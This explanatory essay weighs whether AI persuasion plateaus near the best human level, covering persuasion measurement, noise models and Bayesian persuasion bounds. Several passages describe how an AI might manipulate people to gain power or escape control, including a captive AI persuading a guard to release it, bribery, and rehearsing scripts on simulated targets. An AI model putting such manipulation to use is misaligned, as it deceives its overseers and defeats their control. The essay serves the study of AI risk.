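# Limits on persuasion and manipulation compared with limits on science and engineering

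## What is claimed, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It includes manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far the ability to persuade can grow. The disagreement matters most for a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Such a mind might talk people into serving its ends, or it might build things that make their cooperation unnecessary. Some writers hold that nearly all of its advantage would come from building. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

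1. In persuasion, the returns to intelligence flatten near the level of the best human persuaders.
2. In science and engineering, the returns do not flatten, or they flatten much later.
3. A superintelligence would therefore gain power mainly through technology.

The argument contrasts social skill with technological skill. Social skill is the ability to predict and influence people, and it covers leadership, negotiation and deception as well as persuasion. Technological skill is the ability to discover how the world works and use those discoveries to build things.

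Besides its two premises, the argument needs to assume that a limit on persuasive skill is also a limit on influence, but a machine that persuades no better than the best human might still talk to millions of people at once. It also needs to assume that technological skill turns into power without much help from people who would first need persuading, such as the owners of laboratories and factories.

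### Four meanings of "ceiling"

People who doubt superpersuasion (persuasion clearly stronger than the best humans achieve) often say that persuasion has a low ceiling. This can mean at least four different things.

One kind of limit is absolute, a level of success that no persuader could pass, however able. Noughts and crosses has such a limit, since even a superintelligence could only draw against a careful player. In persuasion, it would mean that no words could get certain people to do certain things. This is easy to believe in extreme cases, such as getting a devoted parent to abandon a child with ten words. But knowing that a limit exists tells us little, because it could be far above anything a human has managed.

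A plateau near the human level is a much stronger claim than an absolute limit. Let S(a) be the success of a persuader with ability a, and let h be the ability of the best human. An absolute limit is a number L that S(a) never exceeds. For a plateau near the human level, L must also be only slightly larger than S(h). The premise about persuasion is that such a plateau exists, so showing that there is some limit does not establish it.

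Diminishing returns mean that each further step in ability adds less success than the step before. Suppose that every doubling of ability gains a persuader two more converts per hundred people. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it gains twenty more. Returns diminish throughout, but there is no plateau until the persuader runs out of people to convert. However, intelligence has no natural scale, and if we count ability in doublings, the same curve becomes a straight line. This kind of rescaling can remove diminishing returns, but not a limit or a plateau. A useful comparison with engineering would have to measure how much the same increase in ability adds in each field.

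Gains in persuasion may also appear to flatten because of the method rather than the field. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models (AI systems that produce text) on 707 political issues. Additional training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better prompts raised it by as much as 27%.

The last claim is that AI might reach superhuman technological skill years before superhuman social skill, even if both could keep growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes one reason this might happen. AI progress on tasks with checkable results may not carry over to "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to evaluate, and Tadepalli counts persuasion among them. Such a delay would support the argument's conclusion only until AI reached superhuman social skill.

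### Where the question comes from

The best-known statement of the opposing view is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control and win support. Technology research would give it military force, surveillance and space transport. Nothing in the list indicates that either ability reaches a limit early.

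Bostrom, though, counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine that out-argued every living person one at a time would be a superpersuader but might still fall short of that standard. Someone could therefore believe in superpersuasion and reject social manipulation as a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

He also thought that an AI that was strong at AI research might build its own social skills. This complicates the argument that persuasion has a ceiling. If human persuaders level off because they understand psychology poorly, technological skill could raise the ceiling. It would help much less if the limit comes from the people being persuaded.

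The same guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who rejected Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis wrote that a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. His doubt applies to technology as much as to persuasion, so using it to support the premise about persuasion also weakens the premise about engineering.

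Two heads of AI companies have since drawn more attention to the worry about persuasion. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". His prediction contradicts both the idea that persuasion plateaus at the human level and the idea that AI will acquire social skill late. It is compatible with diminishing returns, and even with a plateau slightly above the best humans, since a low plateau would be easy to reach.

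Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave a similar warning on 19 October 2026. He predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would "one-shot" many people, possibly including himself, using a gaming term for beating an opponent with a single attack. *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) pointed out that he named no system that could do this and offered no evidence. Nor did he explain what being one-shotted would involve. His words could cover anything from accepting a false claim on first hearing to giving up one's life's work after a single conversation.

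### How high persuasion might go

Placing such predictions on a scale of levels makes them easier to compare. The scale below comes from an online discussion of AI risk and applies to a system that has no body and can act on people only through text or sound.

1. Subhuman: the system can convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesman could.
2. Ordinary human: it does about as well as someone in the target's own life who badly wants something, or as the best salesman at a local car dealership.
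3. Charismatic leader: it matches the most persuasive people in history and can give someone a cause to live for that they would never have chosen.
4. Personalised mass leader: it does the same to a great many people at once, with a separate approach to each, and coordinates the result.
5. Hypnotic: it can get people to do some things that they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible from outside.
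6. Arbitrary control: it can make a person do anything that their body is capable of.

The ladder comes with a guess that the personalised mass leader is possible, that anything above it would be surprising, and that arbitrary control would be more surprising still. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it shows how much room there is for positions between the camps. Someone can deny that hypnotic persuasion will ever exist and still expect a machine that is as persuasive as a great demagogue and can talk privately with every citizen.

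Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a different scale: the median human, the median professional at their own task, the peak human, and the superhuman. Linch places present systems between the median human and the median professional. The examples of peak human performance are different people for different tasks: Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai for diplomacy, Bill Clinton for political conversation in person, and Donald Trump for television. "The best human" in the argument's premise is therefore ambiguous. A system that equalled each of these people at their own speciality would be a better all-round persuader than any human who has lived, without surpassing the best human in any one speciality.

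Some disagreement about the strongest claims is about definitions. Linch counts relationship-building, the capture of attention and the invention of new ideologies as persuasion, and explicitly includes deception. Economists who study persuasion usually use a narrower definition that excludes payment and coercion. If a machine gained power through bribery or blackmail, that would not show that there is no limit to what words alone can achieve.

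### The percentage-point effect

Much of the evidence on persuasion is reported in one of two units. One is the percentage-point effect, the difference in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people exposed to the persuasion and a control group.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the stance again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Because ratings can drift for reasons other than persuasion, a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Elite competitive debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them further still.

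An average of this kind doesn't show who moved or whether anyone changed sides. Suppose 60 out of 100 people oppose a policy, and a message raises each opponent's rating by 10 points but doesn't change the other 40 people's ratings. The average rises by 6 points. If the opponents all started at 45, they have all crossed the midpoint and now support the policy. If they all started at 20, they all still oppose it.

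This is why counts of converts can look much more dramatic than average shifts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI supported it afterward. The figure ranged from 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders, although their average effects were only about 5 to 10 points. These shares also include any people who would have crossed the midpoint after a chat about something else.

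The scale also has a ceiling, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points, whoever is talking to them. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 points among those with fairly high initial agreement. The researchers suggest that part of this difference may come from the second group having less room to change. Researchers could easily mistake this ceiling effect for a plateau in persuasive skill.

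### The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate is the share of people not already convinced whom a message convinces, among those it reaches. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare field studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors. Their formula, in percent, is:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / ((eT − eC) × (1 − y0))

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, eT and eC are the shares of those groups whom the message reaches, and y0 is the share who would have done so with no message.

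The formula comes from a simple model in which a message reaches people at random and convinces a fixed fraction f of those who would not otherwise have acted. If the message reaches a share e of a group, the share who act is y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). The formula is the result of subtracting the control group's version of this expression from the treatment group's, solving for f, and multiplying by 100 to get a percentage. When y0 is unobserved, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use yC instead, which works well if few people in the control group saw the message or if the effect is small.

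Suppose a message raises agreement from 40% to 46%, and it reaches everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group. Of every 100 people, 60 did not already agree, and the message convinced 6 of them, so the persuasion rate is 6/60, or 10%. If the message had reached only half of the treatment group, the same rise would give a rate of 20%.

These adjustments can greatly change how large an effect appears. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the hypothetical example of a mailing that raises voter turnout by one percentage point. If the mailing reached only 10% of the treatment group, and 80% of people were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In a real case from the 1920s, a card reminding people to register as voters raised registration from 33% to 42%, a persuasion rate of 13.4%.

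The persuasion rate depends on the message, the channel and the audience as well as the persuader's skill. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven that the survey describes, door-to-door canvassing to get people to vote had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, compared with 1.0% for mailed cards with the same content. To detect a plateau in skill, a researcher would have to hold the channel and the audience fixed and vary only the persuader's ability.

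The formula can also exaggerate persuasion, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that it often does. The paper compares it with the causal persuasion rate, which is the probability that someone acts with the message, given that they would not have acted without it. In the mailing example, the formula could exaggerate if the mailing reached unusually reluctant voters. If 50% of them would have voted without it, instead of 80%, then it persuaded 10 of every 50 who would otherwise not have voted, and the true rate among them was 20%, not 50%.

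### Saying and doing

Either measure can be applied to what people say or to what they do. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define persuasive communication by the sender's interest in changing behaviour, and leave out research that relies mainly on self-reported attitudes. The two are worth separating because acting takes time, money or personal exposure, while moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort. Many people who agree with a cause have never done anything for it, and a persuader can get them to act without changing their opinion.

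*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both outcomes in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions. Signing required entering their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

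But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. Supplying information about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes moved mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

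With only 15 and eight points to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. The strategies also differed fairly little in the signatures they won, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the results caution against assuming that a limit on one outcome is also a limit on the other. A persuader who can no longer shift opinions may still be able to get many more supporters to act. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and participants did it after a conversation they were paid to have, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether words could move people to make a serious sacrifice.

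## Why social skill might stop near the human level

Nobody has measured persuasion far above the human level, so the arguments for a plateau near the human level are indirect. Some sceptics argue that social life is too disorderly to reward much skill. Others argue that evolution has already brought people close to the best possible social skill.

### The skill-ceiling argument

An argument posted on an online forum casts doubt on superhuman persuasion by comparing the skill ceilings of different fields, the levels beyond which more ability brings no further success. It goes roughly like this:

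1. How well someone can do in a field depends on the field's ceiling as well as on their intelligence and resources.
2. Tic-tac-toe has a very low ceiling. Medicine and law have moderately high ones, since they take years to learn and most people could not become good doctors. Chess and mathematics have very high ones, and a tiny group dominates everybody else.
3. Very high ceilings are rare. They usually go with clear rules, an objective measure of success and little noise (variation in results that has nothing to do with skill).
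4. Persuasion and politics lack all of these features, and people also resist hostile attempts to influence them.
5. Persuasion and politics therefore probably have fairly modest ceilings.

Some evidence for this argument comes from human persuaders. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, which makes it hard to tell talent from being the right person at the right time. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. Once salespeople reach a basic standard, their success depends mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Political forecasting is similar to political talent but easier to score, and even the best forecasters beat others only over limited periods.

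All of this fits a low ceiling on social skill, but it also fits a high ceiling that no human has come near. The spread of ability among people doesn't show how much higher ability could go. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where human performance levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Before AlphaFold, an observer could easily have concluded that accuracy could not go much higher.

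The third step also groups together features that don't always occur together. Poker has clear rules and an exact score, but it also involves chance, hidden information and opponents who bluff and adapt. Computer programs have still beaten top professionals at it, so noise and hostile opponents are not enough to keep the limit on skill near the human level.

Unlike poker, persuasion has no fixed rules and perhaps no good measure of success. *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* argues that the ability is too loosely defined to test, and that any strict benchmark would quickly become useless as people optimised for it. This is a serious problem for measuring charisma or leadership. But votes, sales and donations are easy to count, so a persuader who wants only those has a clear target.

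One reply is that the argument holds for mass persuasion but not for private conversation. A speech to a nation has to use the same words for everyone, so its success depends on a few broad facts about the audience. A competent campaign can learn many of these from polls. Someone talking to one person can use that person's history, worries and reactions to decide what to say next. The best orators could therefore be close to the limit for speeches, while the limit for conversation could be much higher.

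### What noise does to skill

The skill-ceiling argument depends heavily on noise, and a simple model shows the limits of its effect. Suppose two persuaders compete for the same person's vote. Each persuader's result is their skill plus a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The higher result wins.

If the better persuader has a skill advantage of d, the difference between the two results has mean d and standard deviation s√2, because the variances of independent random amounts add. The better side therefore wins with probability:

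P = Φ(d / (s√2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With d = 1, the better side wins 99.8% of the time when s = 0.25, but only 64% of the time when s = 2. Someone who watched a few of the noisier contests, with s = 2, would struggle to tell which persuader was better and might conclude that skill hardly mattered.

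Now suppose the two sides meet in n independent contests and we compare their average results. The noise in an average shrinks in proportion to √n, so the better side's average is higher with probability Φ(d√n / (s√2)). For d = 1 and s = 2, this gives:

| Number of contests | Chance that the better side has the higher average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 99.98% |

The skill advantage is the same in every row. Noise makes skill hard to detect when contests are rare, but does not limit what it can achieve over many contests. A politician may run for president two or three times in a lifetime, while a canvasser knocks on thousands of doors and a chatbot can hold millions of conversations.

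Noise doesn't cap skill in a single contest either. With s = 2, increasing the advantage from 1 to 4 raises the better side's chance of winning from 64% to 92%, and an advantage of 8 raises it to 99.8%. Something other than noise might still prevent any persuader from getting that far ahead.

The model assumes that the contests are independent, but in politics they often aren't. A recession, a scandal or a general distrust of machines could affect all of a persuader's conversations at once. If half of the variance in the difference between the two sides came from causes that stayed the same in every contest, the better side would have the higher average over 100 contests only 69% of the time. More contests would barely raise that figure.

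People also adapt to persuasion. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post about how an AI might gain political power, reports an objection from a friend of its author. The friend argued that software can be hacked suddenly, but a society notices new tricks and pushes back. In the model, the persuader's advantage d would shrink over successive contests. The post replies that an AI could back many human politicians at once and put more effort into those who made progress. If each of 100 politicians had an independent 1% chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. But that success would come more from the number of attempts than from unusual skill, and the attempts might not stay independent, because a public that discovered the AI was backing one politician would become more suspicious of the others.

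Some of what looks like noise may be the persuader's ignorance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that our understanding is too limited for us to tell how random the world is. A salesman may lose a customer for no reason he can see, when a more observant one would have noticed her glance at the clock. For the more observant salesman, s is smaller. Cutting s from 2 to 1 raises the better side's chance in a single contest from 64% to 76%. Some randomness would remain however much the persuader noticed, because nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead without near-perfect information about its present state. Nobody knows how much of the noise in an ordinary conversation is of this kind.

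Noise may do more to prevent people from becoming skilled at persuasion than to limit what skilled persuaders can achieve. If the better of two approaches wins only 64% of the time, it takes many trials to find out which is better. Such scarce feedback would make persuasion slow to learn, for machines as well as people. But it would not lower the highest level of skill possible, and if practice teaches people little, even the best of them may be far below that level.

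### What evolution would have improved

Another argument for a plateau comes from human evolution. A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that the ability to persuade others has long affected people's reproductive success, so evolution would have improved it far more than mathematical ability. The commenter guesses that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion.

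Two hypotheses about primates support the first part of this argument. According to the social brain hypothesis, associated with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in complicated groups. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten helped to develop, emphasises the advantages of forming alliances, deceiving rivals and seeing through their deceptions. Other researchers give more weight to finding food. Even if social life was the main cause of large brains, neither hypothesis implies that human social skill is close to the maximum.

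Long selection for an ability usually produces something good by the standards of living things. Cheetahs evolved to run fast, but cars are much faster. Human persuasion evolved in brains that had to use little energy and fit through a birth canal. Selection also favoured people who left more descendants, who were not necessarily the most persuasive. Someone who manipulated others too well could lose their trust, and with it the help they needed to survive.

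Our ancestors also did most of their persuading face to face, among people they knew. Evolution could not have prepared humans in the same way for typing messages to strangers, so human persuaders may be further from the limit in text than in person. In the experiment on British policy by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems beat elite debaters in text conversations. That result is weak evidence about how they would compare in person, where evolution should have helped humans most.

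Selection acted on targets as well as persuaders. Whenever persuaders became better at exploiting others, people who could resist them gained an advantage. This history should have made people harder to persuade, which supports a low ceiling on persuasion. But it also means that the success of human persuaders depends on how their skill compares with their targets' resistance, and the two can be evenly matched while both are far from the best possible.

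Defences also tend to work best against the kinds of attacker that shaped them. Reed warblers have evolved some ability to spot a cuckoo's egg, yet once the egg hatches they will feed a cuckoo chick much larger than themselves. People judge a speaker partly by signs that are hard for another human to fake. A long, thoughtful reply suggests that the writer cares, because it took time to write. A language model can produce the same reply in seconds, so such a reply is now much weaker evidence of care. People can learn this within a few years, far faster than they could evolve a defence, and some readers already ignore text that looks machine-written. How persuasive AI is will depend partly on whether people learn faster than it improves.

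The commenter who made the evolutionary argument also had doubts about it, because language models can already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and persuasive comments for r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Another participant replied that these settings reward research and careful reasoning, which may have little to do with raw persuasiveness, such as a cult leader's ability to win followers. The commenter agreed.

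The long evolution of human social skill is a better reason to expect machines to take longer to reach the human level than to expect them to stop there. Walking and grasping are also ancient abilities, and engineers found them harder to give to machines than chess, but few people would conclude that no robot could be more agile than a human.

### Persuading people against their own interest

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

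Their reason is a version of the argument from noise. They accept that machines can far outperform people where human speed is the main limit, as in chess. In many other areas, they think, the randomness of events causes a high "irreducible error", and people already perform close to the limit this sets. That people are already close to the limit needs separate evidence, because a limit alone does not imply that machines will stop near the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their views apply to everything people call AI, so the prediction is not only about the weaknesses of language models.

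On a podcast from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Narayanan suggested that AI may not become much better than professionals at writing, because there may be little room left for improvement and it isn't clear what better writing would mean. He also said that no "magic piece of text" could persuade you of something you never wanted to believe. That would be an absolute limit on persuasion, not a plateau near the human level. The difficulty of defining better writing applies less to persuasion, because even if people never agree on what makes one novel better than another, they can count how many readers changed their minds.

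The prediction is harder to refute than it may appear because it covers only persuading people to act against their self-interest. Talking a surrounded gunman into surrendering is impressive, but it doesn't count against the prediction if, as is likely, surrender was his best option anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise tests in which people only say whether they believe a claim, because people lose nothing by changing their answer. They also discount a test in which an AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily.

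That objection also applies to a more recent experiment, described in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The result is strong evidence that AI can outperform trained humans at getting people to give money, but it doesn't directly test the prediction, because a donor may care about children more than about the money and have no regrets.

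*AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events are already proving both predictions wrong. On persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which the language model GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates. But changing someone's mind in a debate is different from getting them to act against their own interests. The essay also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases involve the most serious kind of harm, but they don't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a trained human with the same access to the same person could have done as much.

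The essay reports forecasting results from the Forecasting Research Institute. Language models had already passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind "superforecasters", the people with the best records. The institute's trend line had the models catching up with superforecasters by mid-2027. The prediction allows AI to match trained humans, but a large and lasting lead would contradict it. Such a lead would also weaken the case on persuasion, because Narayanan and Kapoor give the same reason for expecting a limit in both fields.

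The prediction also depends on what counts as acting against self-interest. If people must know that they are harming themselves, the prediction covers only rare cases and leaves out most victims of investment fraud, who usually believe they are making a good investment when they send their savings. If the act only has to be harmful in fact, these victims count, and the question becomes whether AI can deceive people better than a skilled fraudster can. The second reading is more relevant to a machine seeking power, since its helpers would not need to know that they were harming themselves.

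The economist Bryan Caplan, in *So Far*, agrees that a badly designed AI could have reasons to persuade its programmers that it was friendly. But he sees no good reason to expect AI to gain capability very rapidly or to open up huge differences in ability. Like Davis's objection to Bostrom, his doubt applies to technology as much as to persuasion.

### Room above the best human

One reply to all of these arguments, from an online exchange about whether an AI could surpass the most successful cult leaders, is that the sceptic has the burden of proof. The most extreme case anyone has seen is a poor guide to the most extreme case possible. For example, Socrates might have thought that nothing could get colder than about 40°F (4°C), because Athens rarely did. Absolute zero is about 500 Fahrenheit degrees lower, and scientists located it through careful experiments and a theory of why it had to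 be there.

The comparison is fair insofar as every persuader on record has had a human brain, just as Socrates had experienced only the weather of one region. We can learn a lot about the range of human ability from billions of human persuaders, but much less about what a different kind of mind could do. Still, the reply only removes a bad reason for believing in a plateau near the human level. It doesn't show there is a lot of room above that level, and anyone who claims there is needs evidence too. A theory of persuasion comparable to the theory of absolute zero would explain why a target can't be persuaded any further.

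People who think superpersuasion is possible give several reasons why social skill could exceed the human level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, argues that an advanced AI could have the skills of many different human persuaders, think much faster than any of them, and track every small reaction of its target, including body language. A commenter on the post adds that most people are susceptible to someone, even if any one great persuader may fail with most people.

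Suppose ten great persuaders can each win over 10% of the population. If their successes are independent, about 65% of people (1 − 0.9¹⁰) are susceptible to at least one of them. A machine that could imitate all ten and choose the right one for each person would win over far more people than any of them, without inventing a new technique. But if all ten appeal to the same gullible tenth of the population, combining them gains nothing. The machine would also have to choose well the first time, because a failed approach can make someone wary.

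Some methods of persuasion may not work at all for a machine, because the same words can have different effects when they come from a large, frightening man, a small child or a computer. Mowshowitz replies that an AI that needed a human presence could get one, if necessary by using an earpiece to tell a person what to say. But that person would not have a long friendship with the target unless the AI recruited an existing friend.

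A machine might also rehearse its arguments on a simulation of the person it wants to persuade, much as a chess program plays out many possible continuations and compares the results before choosing a move. A participant in the discussion of *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an accurate enough simulation would turn persuasion into an optimisation problem. The persuader would try many arguments on the simulation and use whichever worked best.

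In chess, though, the rules specify exactly what each move does, and nobody has such rules for a person. A search for the most effective script will also tend to find scripts that score well because of errors in the simulation. Suppose 1,000 scripts are equally persuasive, but the simulation's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The top-scoring script will appear about 16 points better than the average but will work no better on the real person. Comparing the simulation with real conversations would reduce these errors. How much a machine could gain from rehearsal therefore depends on how accurately it can model a particular person and how many real people it can practise on.

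Finally, some people argue that most fields reward more cognitive ability than nearly anyone has, because success in almost every field correlates with general cognitive ability, even among the most able people. Critics answer that the correlation is not very strong and varies between fields. *AI is Not Normal Technology* discusses a related objection from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who notes that the most powerful people in the world are not the smartest. The essay replies that power also takes courage and goals, and that powerful people can hire the intelligence they lack.

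Another commenter on *The Three AI Pills* points out a selection effect that can mislead people into believing that brilliant programmers are socially inept, and therefore that intelligence does little for social skill. We mostly notice people who are outstanding at something, so someone with poor social skills has to be an excellent programmer to get our attention, while a charming person doesn't. The two skills will therefore seem opposed among the people we notice, even if they are unrelated or go together in the whole population. Similarly, professional baseball pitchers have a reputation as bad hitters, although most of them would be the best hitter on an amateur team.

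If social success kept rising with intelligence up to the smartest people alive, that would be evidence against a plateau below their level. But it would not show how far the rise continues beyond them, because there are no smarter people to measure.

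## How far a message can move the person who receives it

Economists have a theory of persuasion that, like the theory of absolute zero, sets a limit and explains why nothing can pass it. The theory applies to an idealised target who draws exactly the right conclusion from every piece of evidence. Real people make mistakes, so what the limit implies for them depends on which mistakes they make and how well a persuader can exploit them.

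### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can gain by persuading a target who knows exactly what the persuader is trying to do. In their model, the persuader decides how to produce evidence, such as which tests to run, but can't hide or falsify the results. The target knows how the evidence was produced and sees the result. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a probability, and then does whatever is best for her.

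Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Before the investigation, she and the prosecutor both put that probability at 30%. With no evidence, she would always acquit. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time.

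The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it incriminates 30 of each. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

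The investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about all 40 of the people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which again makes 70.

The prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases because the judge's belief in guilt after the investigation must, on average, equal her belief before it. Her belief ends at 0% in 40 of every 100 cases and 50% in the other 60, which averages to the 30% she started with. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should already have raised it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this rule holds for every design of the investigation, and that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction on the beliefs a persuader can produce.

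### The general bound

The same reasoning gives a limit for any claim and any action. Let p be the target's belief in the claim beforehand and t the belief at which she would act, with p below t. Let q be the probability that the persuader gets her to act. Her final belief is at least t with probability q, and it is never below zero, so its average is at least q × t. But the average must equal p. Therefore:

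q ≤ p / t

For the judge, the bound is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, so the prosecutor's design is the best possible. A persuader reaches the bound by leaving the target either certain that the claim is false or only just convinced enough to act.

The bound is very low for a resistant target. Suppose a guard thinks there is a 1% chance that a captive AI is telling the truth about an emergency, and will release the AI only if he becomes at least 90% sure that it is. The best possible persuader would succeed with probability 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%.

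Both numbers in the formula describe the target, so a superintelligence faces the same 1.1% limit as an ordinary person. Talking for longer doesn't raise the limit, because the average rule covers everything the guard learns during the conversation. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other rules of communication, including those that allow lying, would let the persuader gain more, as long as the target remains a perfect Bayesian.

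Intelligence can still affect how close a persuader gets to the bound. Robertson extends the example to a judge who feels a wrongful conviction as a loss, and stresses how much depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how loss-averse she is. If a wrongful conviction is twice as bad for her as a correct verdict is good, she convicts only when she thinks guilt is at least 75% likely, and the best design wins 40% of the time. A prosecutor who wrongly thought she would convict at 50% would always produce evidence too weak to persuade her, and would never win. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a similar problem, in which the prosecutor doesn't know how likely the judge thinks guilt is.

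A persuader can also choose what to ask for. The guard who needs to be 90% sure before releasing the AI might pass a message to his manager if he were only 5% sure, and for that request the bound is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%. Changing people's incentives or making an action easier can lower t too. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes both from persuasion, which works by providing information. The bound covers only the effect of information, so an AI that could offer the guard a large bribe might succeed far more often than 1.1% of the time.

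Finally, the 1.1% figure assumes that the guard's starting belief is accurate. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion when the two sides start with different beliefs. Suppose the guard is wrong and the chance of an emergency is really 50%. Then an honest and conclusive test would persuade him half the time. So the bound doesn't limit a persuader who can prove something true that the target thinks unlikely.

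### When the target can't check

A persuader often has no evidence to show and can only make claims that the target can't check. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that, if both sides reason perfectly, cheap talk carries less information the further their interests diverge.

Suppose an adviser knows how much you should spend on an alarm system. As far as you know, any amount from £0 to £100 is equally likely to be right. He wants you to spend £10 more than is best for you, and he dislikes your going over that amount as much as your falling short of it. If you believed whatever figure he gave, he would add £10 to the truth, so you can't take his exact figures at face value.

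A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose he says "low" when the right amount is below £30 and "high" when it is above. You would then spend £15 or £65, the middle of each range. If the right amount is exactly £30, he wants you to spend £40. That is halfway between £15 and £65, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. He prefers "low" when the right amount is below £30 and "high" when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

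No arrangement with three or more ranges would keep him honest. If he wanted you to overspend by £25 or more, even two ranges would fail, and you would learn nothing from his advice. His eloquence would make no difference, because you would know he would say the same thing whatever the truth was. This protection depends on your knowing what he wants.

### Mistakes that raise the limit

According to research reviewed in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), Bayes' rule is a useful standard for how people should respond to information but often a poor description of how they actually respond. Some of their mistakes let a persuader move them far beyond the bound.

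A message can move you further if you misjudge the persuader's motives. If you wrongly believe that an adviser wants what is best for you, you will spend whatever amount he recommends, so he can make you overspend by as much as he likes. This is a common problem with salespeople who seem to be friends. It may be worse with a chatbot, since few users know what its makers trained it to do.

People may also forget that a persuader has chosen what to show them. For example, a forensic test might incriminate every guilty defendant and 5% of innocent ones. A judge who starts out 30% sure of guilt should be about 90% sure after a single incriminating test. But if the prosecutor secretly runs up to 20 independent tests of this kind and reports only one that incriminates the defendant, he will find one for 64% of innocent defendants. If the judge thinks only one test was run, the prosecutor will win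 convictions in 75% of all cases, above the 60% bound, and most of the people he convicts will be innocent.

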